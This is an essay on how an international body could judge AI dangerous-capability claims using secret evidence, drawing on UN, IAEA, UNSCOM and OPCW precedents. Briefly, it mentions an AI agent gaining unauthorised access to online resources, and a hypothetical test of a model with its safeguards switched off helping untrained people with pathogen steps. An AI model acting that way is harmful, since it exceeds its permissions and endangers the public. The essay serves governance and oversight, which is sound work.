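The nearest international equivalent is the Ombudsperson who examines requests for removal from the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. States can propose names on the basis of intelligence, and people on the list face frozen assets and travel bans. The Council created the post in 2009, partly in response to the European court ruling in the Kadi case.

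The Ombudsperson gathers information from states, usually for up to four months, then spends about two months in dialogue with the person seeking removal from the list. The Ombudsperson then sends the sanctions committee a report with a recommendation. If the recommendation is removal, the person comes off the list after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides otherwise or a member refers the case to the Council. A single state that opposes removal therefore can't keep a name on the list simply by refusing to agree, whereas in the North Korea sanctions committee it could delay a decision that way.

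Unlike a British special advocate, the Ombudsperson can question the person after reading secret material, though without revealing it. But the Ombudsperson is a neutral investigator and does not argue for that person, so B would probably want an advocate as well.

The Ombudsperson cannot force a state to hand over classified information. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson lists agreements and less formal arrangements for access, beginning with Austria in July 2011, and says that some states share material case by case without either. By August 2017 it had 19 agreements or arrangements (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2017), covering about a tenth of the UN's members, but the number matters less than whether the state that supplied the intelligence in a given case is among them.

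By September 2024, the sanctions committee had decided 102 cases through the full process and granted 71 requests for removal (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). The first 70 successful requests took 65 individuals and 28 organisations off the list (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). The high rate of removals doesn't prove that most of the original listings were wrong. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information to justify a listing now, so someone who has cut ties to a group can come off the list even if the original evidence was sound. People with weak cases may also be less likely to apply.

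The Council has extended the office's mandate until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) warned the committee that its contracts and structure did not fully guarantee its independence, though the Ombudsperson said no one had ever tried to influence a recommendation. A finding body's reviewer should have a fixed term and a budget that neither A nor B can cut.

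### A gist for State B

Suppose the finding body told B only that "reliable information shows that a model trained in your country can help people make pathogens". B could do little except deny it. A more useful gist would state that in the first half of the year, B's company switched off the safeguards on a particular version of its model and tested it on people with no laboratory training, and that about half of them completed the main steps with the model's help and about a tenth without it. B could then look for the test and check whether the participants were untrained.

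Each detail that would help B reply could also help it find A's source.

| Detail in the gist | How B could use it to reply | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Show that A tested an altered copy | A's access, if the version is secret |
| Date of the test | Produce the logs, or show that no such test took place | Who was present |
| Ability alleged, in the agreement's words | Dispute that it meets the trigger | Very little |
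| Success rates with and without the model | Compare them with its own results | Which document A has, if the figures are exact |
| Safeguards, tools and extra training | Argue that A's testers created the ability themselves | How A obtained the model |
| Whether the sources are independent | Argue that they all repeat one mistake | That a witness exists |

The finding body could give a range of dates and round the figures. Rounding helps protect the source, because a company that suspects leaks might give each manager a report with slightly different numbers, and an exact figure would then identify who leaked it. B's special advocate could argue for narrower dates if B had run too many tests in that range to find the right one.

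A specific gist would also help the finding body reach the right answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that after reading A's evidence the body thinks there is a 72 percent chance that the model has crossed the trigger. With a specific gist, B could produce a convincing rebuttal 80 percent of the time if the model were under the trigger and 10 percent of the time if it were over. A rebuttal would then lower the probability to 24 percent, and a failure to produce one would raise it to 92 percent. With a vague gist, B might produce a convincing rebuttal only 20 percent of the time if the model were under the trigger, and still 10 percent of the time if it were over. A rebuttal would then lower the probability to 56 percent, and a failure to produce one would raise it only to 74 percent. B's failure to rebut a vague accusation is therefore only weak evidence that the accusation is true.

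### A technical expert for B's advocate

A good lawyer could notice that a witness had changed her story or that A's intercept was missing a page. The lawyer would be much less likely to notice that a test's instructions gave away part of the answer, that the people who used the model had more training than those who didn't, or that A's testers had given the model the dangerous ability by training it further. B's own engineers could find these faults quickly, but A wants to hide the material from them.

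The advocate would therefore need a cleared technical expert from the start, with access to the full test and time to rerun it. One expert might not be enough, because someone who understands how to test language models may know little about pathogens. The finding body should keep a list of such experts and pay them itself. If advocates had to find and clear an expert for each case, their power might be largely illusory, as British advocates describe theirs. The expert should also help write the advocate's questions to B before communication is cut off, since a lawyer may not know which training records to ask about.

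### How B differs from a British claimant

A gist that would be safe to give to an individual could expose a source to B, which has its own intelligence services. A person under a control order can do little with a gist except answer it, but B could compare the dates in a gist with its company's door records, phone logs and lists of who opened a file. A might reasonably insist on less detail, or on time to move a witness to safety before B receives anything.

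B would also need less detail than most claimants, because the evidence may concern its own model. B's company can search its logs and test the model again, while a man accused of attending a training camp may have no records of where he was. A short gist is therefore easier to justify if B and its company cooperate. But if the company has hidden the test from B's government, B may honestly deny something that happened. The company should also receive the gist and have its own advocate, since its interests may differ from B's.

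If A withholds a test transcript only because it contains laboratory steps, the finding body would not need a closed hearing, because B could get those steps from its own model anyway. A few of B's experts could read the transcript in a secure room and then discuss it with B's lawyers, which a special advocate who had read it could not do. The finding body should exclude B only from material that would expose a source or a method of collection.

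British claimants must also accept an advocate appointed by the government's own legal adviser. B would probably reject an advocate whom A had chosen or vetted, and A would probably not show its intercept to one whom B had chosen freely. The agreement could let B choose from a list approved in advance by the finding body. The official who clears the advocate's messages to B should also be independent of A, so that A does not learn B's defence from the advocate's questions.

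## Vetting the people who see the evidence

Before the finding body approves an advocate, expert or examiner, someone has to check that the person is unlikely to pass on what they read. Governments leave this to their security services, which look at a candidate's debts, criminal record and foreign contacts, interview acquaintances and search intelligence files. An international body has no police powers or intelligence files, and few states would let foreign officials investigate their citizens. Its staff also come from countries that spy on one another. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who took part in the IAEA's work in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, notes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency's employees have no formal vetting or security clearance.

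The finding body would need vetted people, called cleared intermediaries, to examine secret evidence and report a conclusion to those who may not see it. It could rely on governments to vet them, apply its own rules, or admit only people from countries that already have the secret information.

### Clearance by the home state

NATO and the European Union rely on their member states to vet people. A Dutch official who needs to read NATO secrets gets a clearance from the Dutch authorities, and the other members accept it. For EU secrets, the official's own country investigates them, and the EU institution then authorises access.

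This works because the members are mostly allies and have agreed on minimum standards, but each depends on the least careful member. In 2009 an Estonian court sentenced Herman Simm to twelve and a half years in prison for passing secrets, including NATO's, to Russia. He had run the defence ministry's security department, which handled clearances.

State A and State B probably would not accept each other's clearances. If B's security service vouched for an examiner, A might trust her less. The finding body could instead publish a list of candidates and let each state reject a fixed number without giving reasons. The limit matters because states can refuse individual IAEA inspectors and have used that power to weaken inspections. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. The agency's director general said this removed about a third of the core group of its most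 experienced inspectors in Iran.

### Confidentiality rules

The IAEA's statute forbids staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their work. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, makes employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. It must also give a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. The OPCW's director general can discipline staff and, for a serious breach, waive their immunity from prosecution.

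Such rules discourage careless talk and give the organisation grounds to dismiss someone who breaks them. They do little to identify a spy, because a spy will sign any agreement the job requires.

### Libya's weapon designs

The third approach suits information that is dangerous in itself. In late 2001 or early 2002, the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan supplied Libya with documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003, and the IAEA had to find out whether Libya had used the documents. But inspectors from most countries would have learned how to build a bomb by reading them.

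Pullinger's *Libya* (2004) reports that the Libyans had given copies of the weapon drawings to Britain and the United States before the agency's visit that December. By late January the drawings were under seal in Washington, where American experts were to open them with UN officials present, according to VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004). The agency was assured that it could still examine the documents, including forensically, until it had finished checking Libya's account.

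Member states agreed to let two cleared inspectors from two nuclear weapon states handle the weapons investigation. The inspectors read the designs, then investigated whether Libya could build the device. In its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or make the components, and reported no sign that it had tried.

Restricting access by nationality worked because the inspectors' own governments already knew how to make nuclear weapons. The other members had to accept the judgement of two people from the few nuclear-armed states, but they could compare that judgement with what the IAEA found at Libyan sites. The precautions also protected only one set of documents. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form and easy to pass on.

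For State A's test transcript, the equivalent would be to admit experts only from countries whose companies have similar models. That would limit the spread of laboratory methods, but it would leave the decision to the countries with the most to gain or lose from a halt. It would not protect A's intercepted report, because the danger there is that B learns of the source. To protect that report, the body would have to exclude B's citizens and anyone else A suspected of talking to B.

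From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA tried to avoid such restrictions on who could see the evidence. Their Trilateral Initiative would have let inspectors from up to 180 countries verify nuclear material from weapons. Engineers built "information barriers", machines that measured the material and reported a decision without showing the inspector secret data. Kelley writes that the states judged the remaining risk of leaks too high. They declared the project a success in 2002 but never used it.

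### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq, shows that staff supplied by governments may pass findings directly to those governments. According to the United Nations (2000), governments lent the commission most of its staff and kept paying them. During one inspection in 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, later said he had objected strongly and stopped it.

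UNSCOM did some spying of its own because Iraq was moving weapons and papers to hide them from inspectors. In an operation called Shake the Tree, it listened to the radio traffic of the Iraqi units that organised the concealment. Time magazine reported that a leading inspector, Scott Ritter, obtained scanners from Israeli intelligence and that inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. The United States also installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request. It gave the commission's leaders the parts of the intercepts that concerned weapons and withheld the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

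A second American operation, unrelated to disarmament, targeted Iraqi military communications. Gellman (1999) described it in the Washington Post, using documents and unnamed officials. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and for three years its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas inside that could pick up microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which were hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites because the beams were narrow.

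The United States did not tell Ekeus or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, but it did tell their American deputy, Charles Duelfer, partly so that headquarters staff would not interfere. Officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections but thought they were unlikely to be discovered. They also wanted a source that did not depend on an international body, which might stop operating.

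Other people noticed well before the newspapers reported it. UNSCOM's own technicians detected unexplained bursts of radio transmission when American U-2 spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad told his government that the Americans seemed to be eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted his message and asked the US National Security Agency about it in May 1997, but got no explanation.

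In the first public reports, on 6 January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe said that intelligence gathered through UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets. American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq three weeks earlier. Officials replied that the information was a by-product of the inspectors' work (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Gellman's account of the hidden antennas followed on 2 March. Ekeus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians had regularly taken the relay stations apart and should have found anything unusual. Butler told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". American spokesmen, who had earlier denied placing agents on UN teams, declined to repeat the denial.

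### What the disclosures did to the commission

UNSCOM had already lost its access to Iraq before the reports appeared. The Iraqi government had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors had left just before the bombing. But the disclosures made it much harder to send the same commission back, since Iraq had been saying for years that the inspectors were spies. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term. Russia called for UNSCOM's elimination, Springer reported that spring in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

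The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999) recommended more staff on the UN's own payroll, independent purchasing of equipment, and a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence providers. States would give the inspectors information and get none in return, though the two sides could still discuss what a report meant.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Eleven members voted in favour and none against, but three of the five permanent members abstained, which Disarmament Diplomacy described as a possible political weakness. Iraq rejected the new arrangement, and inspections did not resume until November 2002.

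UNMOVIC's organisational plan required most staff to be UN employees who took no instructions from governments. UNMOVIC could use experts paid by their governments only in special circumstances and with its chairman's approval. This made the staff more independent, but UNMOVIC did not automatically keep UNSCOM's experienced people. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those still on government contracts had to compete for the new jobs.

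Clearance by the home state would not have prevented the spying at UNSCOM, because the technicians were spying for the United States and an American check would have found them loyal to it. A finding body should also worry about who installs its computers, because the people in charge of UNSCOM's cameras did more damage than most inspectors could have. It should employ its own technicians and let experts from A and B examine the equipment together.

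The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead openly supports separate verification by the United States and China, so everyone would know that the examiners reported to their own governments. But other countries would have no neutral staff to rely on, and a company would have to assume that anything it showed an examiner would reach that examiner's government.

### Leaks from inspectorates

Some leaks come from staff who think their organisation has got the answer wrong. In March 2019 the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, in the Syrian town of Douma the year before. Two months later, a website published an internal engineering assessment that someone had probably placed the gas cylinders by hand rather than dropped them from an aircraft. An OPCW inquiry found in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality.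 The director general stood by the original conclusion, and in 2023 the organisation's investigators attributed the attack to the Syrian air force.

Russia and Syria used the documents in a long campaign against the finding. One of the former inspectors presented his objections by video at a meeting that Russia arranged for Security Council members. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the OPCW had answered his objections or ignored them, though his disagreement doesn't show that the finding was wrong. A finding body should let examiners record a dissent in the confidential file, so that they have less reason to go to the press. In its published decision, the body should at least disclose that the dissent exists and whether it concerns the main conclusion.

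Outsiders can also steal secrets without recruiting anyone. In 2012 hackers took the email addresses of more than a hundred experts from an old IAEA server and published them. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom it had caught trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a parked car. A list of people cleared to see evidence about AI models would be worth stealing, since a spy could use it to choose whom to approach.

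### Choosing a panel

| Choice | Risk it lowers | Risk it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Small permanent panel | Leaks from a large number of readers | One disloyal member sees every case; knowledge goes out of date |
| National experts called in for each case | Out-of-date knowledge | Reports to home governments; pressure on the experts' careers |
| Pairs of examiners from rival states | A one-sided reading of the evidence | Deadlock; leaks to both governments |
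| Reading room without copying | Theft of documents | Missed errors; a poor record for later reviews |
| Personal liability for leaks | Careless or deliberate disclosure | Fewer candidates; fear of reporting mistakes |
| Immunity from lawsuits and prosecution | Pressure from a state or company | Leaks that nobody punishes |

If each reader independently had a 2 percent chance of leaking something from a case, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 percent with 6 readers and about 45 percent with 30. That favours a small panel. But a spy on a permanent panel could expose the sources in every case for years, while an expert called in once could expose only those in one case. The body could keep a few permanent members to review material that would reveal a source, and bring in outside experts who see only the technical evidence.

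Pairs of rival examiners are most useful when they agree. Suppose A's examiner would say that the trigger was crossed for 90 percent of models that had crossed it and 30 percent of those that had not, while B's would say so for 50 percent and 2 percent. The body starts with a 10 percent probability that a model has crossed the trigger, as before, and the two examiners judge independently. In 1,000 cases, both would say yes for 45 of the 100 models over the trigger and about 5 of the 900 under it, so their agreement would raise the probability to about 89 percent. Only A's examiner would say yes for another 45 models over the trigger and about 265 under it, so the probability after such a split would be only about 15 percent. Only B's examiner would say yes for another 5 models over the trigger, so the pair would split on 50 of those 100. The body would therefore need a third examiner, from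 neither state, to study the reasons for each split.

A reading room stops people from taking files away, but they can still remember what they read, so a ban on copying does very little to protect a source's name or a short laboratory trick. The room can also make the evidence harder to examine. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse after the Hugging Face attack, far too many to work through by hand. Examiners would need an isolated computer that could search the files and rerun the test, and their notes would have to stay in the building.

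Those notes should then go into a secure archive, because if B asked for a review ten years after a halt, the body would need to know what its examiners had seen. The IAEA kept its detailed reports on South Africa's dismantled weapons inside its Vienna headquarters and shared them with no one. It lost the files in the late 1990s, and Kelley writes that when some turned up in 2008, staff shredded them.

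Liability for leaks is hard to enforce because the state best placed to prosecute a leaker may be the one that received the secret. State A is unlikely to punish its own citizen for telling it what was in State B's files. The country that hosts the finding body could criminalize such leaks, and the agreement could oblige members to hand over suspects. The body could also promise to compensate B's company for proven leaks, an obligation the OPCW does not have. That would make the company more willing to cooperate, although it might then blame the body for any theft of its secrets.

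Examiners also need protection from their own governments. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised that Malaysia had to respect the immunity of a Malaysian citizen, Param Cumaraswamy, whom companies were suing over remarks he made as a UN expert. An examiner from B who found against B would need the same protection, and might also need to live in another country. The immunity should cover her findings and official statements, and the head of the body should be able to waive it if she deliberately leaks evidence.

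### Too few qualified people

The best examiners would hold a clearance, understand frontier models and have no stake in a developer, but very few people meet all three conditions. Scher and colleagues guess that there are thousands or tens of thousands of capable AI researchers. The following example assumes 10,000, and its other proportions are invented. If 5 percent held a suitable clearance, 500 would remain. If one in five of those had no shares in a developer, and no job or funding from one, there would be 100. If one in ten of them also knew enough biology to judge State A's test, there would be 10, before A or B had objected to anyone's nationality. The real proportions may differ, but each added requirement removes most of the remaining candidates.

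The body could pair specialists in testing models with specialists in pathogens instead of requiring one person to know both fields, which would bring the first group back to 100. The clearance requirement is harder to relax, because American clearances generally go only to citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign. Clearance can also take months, so the body should have its candidates vetted before a dispute begins. Researchers without clearance could still help design tests and find faults in them, as long as they never saw the intercepted report or the witness's name.

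Financial ties are easier to deal with. Examiners could sell their shares and agree not to work for any developer for two years after they leave. The body would have to pay enough to compete with some of the richest companies in the world, or accept people near the end of their careers. It could borrow staff from government testing institutes, who are more likely to have both skills and clearances, but UNSCOM relied on borrowed staff too. The finding body should at least pay anyone on loan itself and guarantee them a period of employment, so that their government can't recall them in the middle of a case.

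## Partial disclosure to persuade other states

Even if a vetted panel has examined State A's intercepted report, the governments that would have to enforce a halt may want more than the panel's word. A could give them a reason to believe the charge by sharing a tearline, a less classified version of an intelligence report written to avoid exposing the source. The name comes from paper reports with a printed line where the reader could tear off the safer part. A gist, by contrast, helps State B answer the charge.

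### Writing a tearline

*Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the American rules. A tearline's facts and judgements must be consistent with the original report. The author can leave out anything that would identify the source or that a foreign government supplied under restrictions. A threat report marked for originator control generally must come with a tearline. If someone requests one, the agency normally has seven days to respond, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and it must justify a refusal.

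An agency that changes its assessment of a source must also tell the people who received the tearline. A finding body should insist on the same duty. Before Colin Powell's 2003 speech on Iraq, a warning that a source was a fabricator was missed, and this duty could prevent a repeat.

Suppose A's original report describes a phone call on 3 March. In the call, B's head of testing told a colleague that 11 of 20 volunteers with no laboratory training had completed the main steps of making a pathogen with help from version 4.2 of the company's model. Whoever writes the tearline would first leave out the call and both names, to separate the test result from how A learned about it. They could then blur the details, changing "3 March" to "early this year" and "11 of 20" to "about half".

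She also has to consider how else A could have learned each remaining fact. If 40 employees received the result and the public can use the model, B can't easily tell whether A had an intercept, an informant or its own testers. If only the two people on the call knew the result, she should leave it out, because no rewording will protect the source. Waiting can help protect the source. If the company sends the result to 200 employees in May, a tearline written in June would put 200 people under suspicion instead of two, but the company would have had three more months to train the model.

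The agreement should forbid a state that discloses information from inventing a harmless origin for it, such as a leak to a journalist. A false origin could make one source look like two, and the body making the finding would then count the same evidence twice. The state can instead decline to say where the information came from.

### What a disclosure can cost

A disclosure can make A lose more than the source behind it, a risk central to Carnegie and Carson's work on why states withhold what they know. If B's company learns that A knows about its test, it may stop discussing results by phone, send them to fewer people and check who has opened which files. Those changes would also hurt other countries' sources, including some that A doesn't know about.

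The company could also stop running dangerous-capability tests so that there are no results to intercept. Both the company and everyone else would then know less about its model. An agreement could reduce this incentive by requiring developers to run certain tests and treating a missing result as a violation.

A source is worth less to A if it will soon stop producing intelligence anyway. If the company is about to replace its phone system, A loses little by disclosing what it has heard. If A expects the source to provide warning of the company's next three models, A has good reason to wait, although waiting leaves other countries exposed to the current model.

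### Cuba, Iraq and Ukraine

Governments have published intelligence to win support in several crises, with very different results.

| Campaign | What governments showed | Who could check it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Aerial photographs of missile sites | Allied leaders and their photo analysts | Allies backed the United States; the Soviet Union removed the missiles |
| Iraq, 2003 | Recorded calls, satellite photographs, drawings and informants' claims | UN inspectors, for some of the sites and equipment | The Security Council stayed divided; the invasion went ahead |
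| Ukraine, 2021 to 2022 | Troop numbers, maps and warnings of particular Russian plans | Anyone with satellite images, for the troops; nobody outside intelligence services, for the plans | Many allies doubted the warnings until Russia invaded |

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for several days while he decided what to do, and did not mention it when he met the Soviet foreign minister on 18 October. He sent envoys to show allied leaders the photographs around the time of his televised speech on 22 October. Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, still suggested that neutral countries inspect the sites.

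On 25 October 1962 the American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, showed the Security Council enlarged photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, called them fakes and reminded Stevenson that he had shown the UN a photograph in 1961 of a supposedly Cuban aircraft that really belonged to a CIA operation. The new photographs were genuine. Three days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The photographs helped Kennedy win support, but the American naval blockade and a secret promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey probably did more to persuade Khrushchev.

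Publishing the photographs did the United States little harm, because the Soviet Union already knew about the U-2 and had shot one down in 1960. Soviet crews camouflaged their equipment more carefully after Kennedy's speech, but they could no longer hide that it was there. Even with the photographs, American analysts could not confirm that nuclear warheads had reached Cuba, although some were already there, and their estimate of Soviet troops on the island was only a fraction of the actual number.

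Powell showed the Security Council more kinds of evidence on 5 February 2003, and much of it needed interpretation. In one recorded call, an Iraqi officer mentioned a message telling others to inspect scrap areas and abandoned areas. Powell quoted the officer as telling them to "clean out" those areas and make sure nothing was there, an order that does not appear in the State Department's own translation. An order to clear a site before inspectors arrived suggested concealment, whereas an instruction to look for forbidden ammunition could have been part of an effort to obey the UN.

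UN inspectors could test some of Powell's other claims. He had argued from satellite photographs of a munitions site that Iraq had moved chemical weapons before an inspection. Nine days later Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the council that two of the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. In March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that aluminium tubes Powell had linked to uranium enrichment were probably not for that purpose. The United States and its allies could not win enough votes to authorise force, and invaded anyway. Their claims about Iraq's weapons proved wrong, and other governments were still citing that error nearly two decades later when the United States asked for trust over Ukraine.

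The Ukraine campaign began privately in November 2021, when the CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow to warn Russian officials about what the United States had seen, and American intelligence officials briefed NATO allies. In early December American officials gave the Washington Post an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January Britain named a Ukrainian politician as someone Moscow was considering for a puppet government. On 3 February 2022 the United States said that Russia planned to film a staged attack, with actors and corpses, as an excuse to invade. When a reporter asked for proof, the State Department's spokesman replied that the declassified information he had just given was the evidence.

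Commercial satellite images confirmed the troop build-up, so allies mostly argued about what the troops were for. France's top general said after the invasion that his country's intelligence services had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February, and his colleagues had to get him out by road.

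The invasion confirmed the main warning, and Western governments announced heavy sanctions within days. Some other American and British claims remained unconfirmed. The staged film never appeared, perhaps because publicity had ruined the plan or because there was no plan. Many American officials had also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

An AI finding body can't wait for an equivalent event, because that event would be the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. In Ukraine's case, outsiders could also count Russia's forces, and their doubts were about what Russia would do with them. Outsiders can't see anything comparable for B's model, so A needs something else that other governments can check.

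### What an AI tearline could contain

A test score is the easiest evidence to release, especially if A could have obtained it through the company's public service, but other governments would still have to trust A's account of the test. It is therefore most useful when they already know A's record as a tester, or when a neutral laboratory will soon repeat the test.

Governments can check a dated prediction for themselves. A could predict how well the public version of B's model will do on a harmless task that needs similar skills, such as planning a complicated but safe laboratory procedure. Suppose A claims that the model produces a correct plan 70 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for other models. Another government could ask the model for 40 plans and require at least 22 to be correct. If A were right, the model would pass this test about 98 percent of the time, while a model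 with a 40 percent success rate would pass about 4 percent of the time.

A passing score would support A's claim about the harmless task and show that A had described the model accurately. It would not show that the model can help someone make a pathogen, because a model may have one ability without the other. The company could also change the public version before anyone ran the test, so governments should be ready to run it on the day they receive the prediction.

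A could help show that it has access to the company by predicting events there. It might say that the company will delay its next model until June, restrict a certain feature and move a testing team to another city. If someone without inside information had a one in five chance of guessing each correctly, and the three were independent, the chance of guessing all three would be one in 125. Three correct predictions would be good evidence of access but weak evidence that the company had tested its model properly.

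If publishing such a prediction would alert B, A could publish a cryptographic commitment to it and reveal the text later. Governments would then know that A had not written the prediction after the event. A could cheat by publishing many commitments and revealing only the predictions that came true, so the finding body should number the commitments and require A to reveal every prediction within an agreed time. A could still keep a prediction secret to protect a source, but the body should count it as failed when judging A's record.

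A live demonstration would be more convincing, if A can arrange one safely. Cleared visitors from several countries could bring sealed tasks, pick some at random and watch the model attempt them. They should see every attempt, because A could otherwise repeat a task until the model succeeded and show only that attempt. They would also need to check that A had not altered the model, which they could do if B's company had registered a commitment to its weights. If A had stolen those weights, the demonstration would reveal the theft.

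Demonstrations suit hacking better than biology. A could build a copy of a computer network, let the model attack it in front of the visitors and keep the details secret until engineers fixed the flaws. Testing whether novices can make a pathogen takes much longer and should use a harmless substitute. Visitors would probably see only part of such a trial and have to rely on A's records for the rest.

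### What Mythos did to classified systems

A careless summary can misstate a finding before any other government has seen the evidence. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". The Associated Press reported that he attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command.

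Later that month an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing important software. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

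A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might be able to use. Exploiting it can take much more work, and other defences may still stop the attack. Warner described intrusion, but the official confirmed only the discovery of flaws. The official also spoke of "certain vulnerabilities", without saying that they affected almost all of the classified systems.

The official's account doesn't prove Warner wrong, because the model might have exploited the flaws later, or Rudd might have told Warner about other results. The official was anonymous and may have wanted to calm the public or protect the agencies' reputation. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders therefore have two second-hand accounts and no public text of what Rudd told Warner. The opinion piece in Persuasion presented Warner's claim as if Rudd himself had confirmed it.

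The difference between finding flaws in a system and breaking into it could decide a case. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers tried a model on 20 systems, and it found flaws in 18, wrote working attacks for 6 and gained entry to 2. Someone in a hurry might report that the model had "got into almost all of them", although it had entered only a tenth. The model might well have met a trigger based on the ability to find serious flaws, but it would fall far short of one based on the ability to break into most well-defended systems.

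A tearline for such a test should give separate counts of flaws found, working attacks written and systems entered. It should also describe the access the testers gave the model and how much they helped it. The testers should approve the final wording, and officials who discuss the result in public should stick to it.

How a model compares with others also matters. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and business leaders asked the administration to lift its order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos models. They wrote that the models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good". If they were right, a finding against Mythos alone would leave similar models in use. A dangerous model is still dangerous when its competitors can do the same things, so a finding body might have to examine several developers at once.

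### The US-China incident channel

A tearline for a rival is much harder to write than one for an ally, because the rival is the government from which A most needs to hide its source. The United States and China have begun to build a channel for warnings about AI but have published few details of what it would carry.

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States. The next day, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the agreement, which are similar except that the American one refers to "SI incidents", for super intelligence, and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". The Greek outlet InfoCom reported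 in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the American announcement did not specify what would count as an incident or what each government would tell the other.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology consultant Paul Triolo suggested warnings for cases in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in the United States or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Both standards concern what a model has done, so neither would trigger a warning if a company discovered in a private test that its model could help make a pathogen.

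Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents, since it can't share incidents it doesn't know about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information.

By mid-November the governments had made little of this public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list the work on model testing that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected. The article also noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

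The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November brought general support for more talks. Xi Jinping called for closer communication about AI's safety risks, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed. The day after the meeting, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them, according to AsiaOne.

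The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the US and Chinese governments had confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Each government would use the channel, as Bessent describes it, to report serious incidents involving its own models. Such a report would be fairly credible, because a government rarely gains by admitting that its companies have lost control of a model. But governments would be tempted to wait until they understood the problem, or until the other side had noticed. A deadline for a brief initial notice, with details to follow, would make waiting harder to excuse.

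Either side could also use the channel to ask about the other's models. A could ask B to check tests that a company ran over several months, without explaining why. B could then find the problem and fix it before A took its evidence to other governments. But B might warn the company, which could delete the logs. A should therefore ask only after it has secured another copy of the evidence, or when stopping the training matters more than proving what happened.

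## States that cannot check the evidence themselves

The United States and China can each compare the other's warnings with what their own developers and intelligence agencies know. Few other governments could do this before deciding whether to support a halt. A UN scientific panel reported that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13 (The Indian Express, *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*). The panel also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*).

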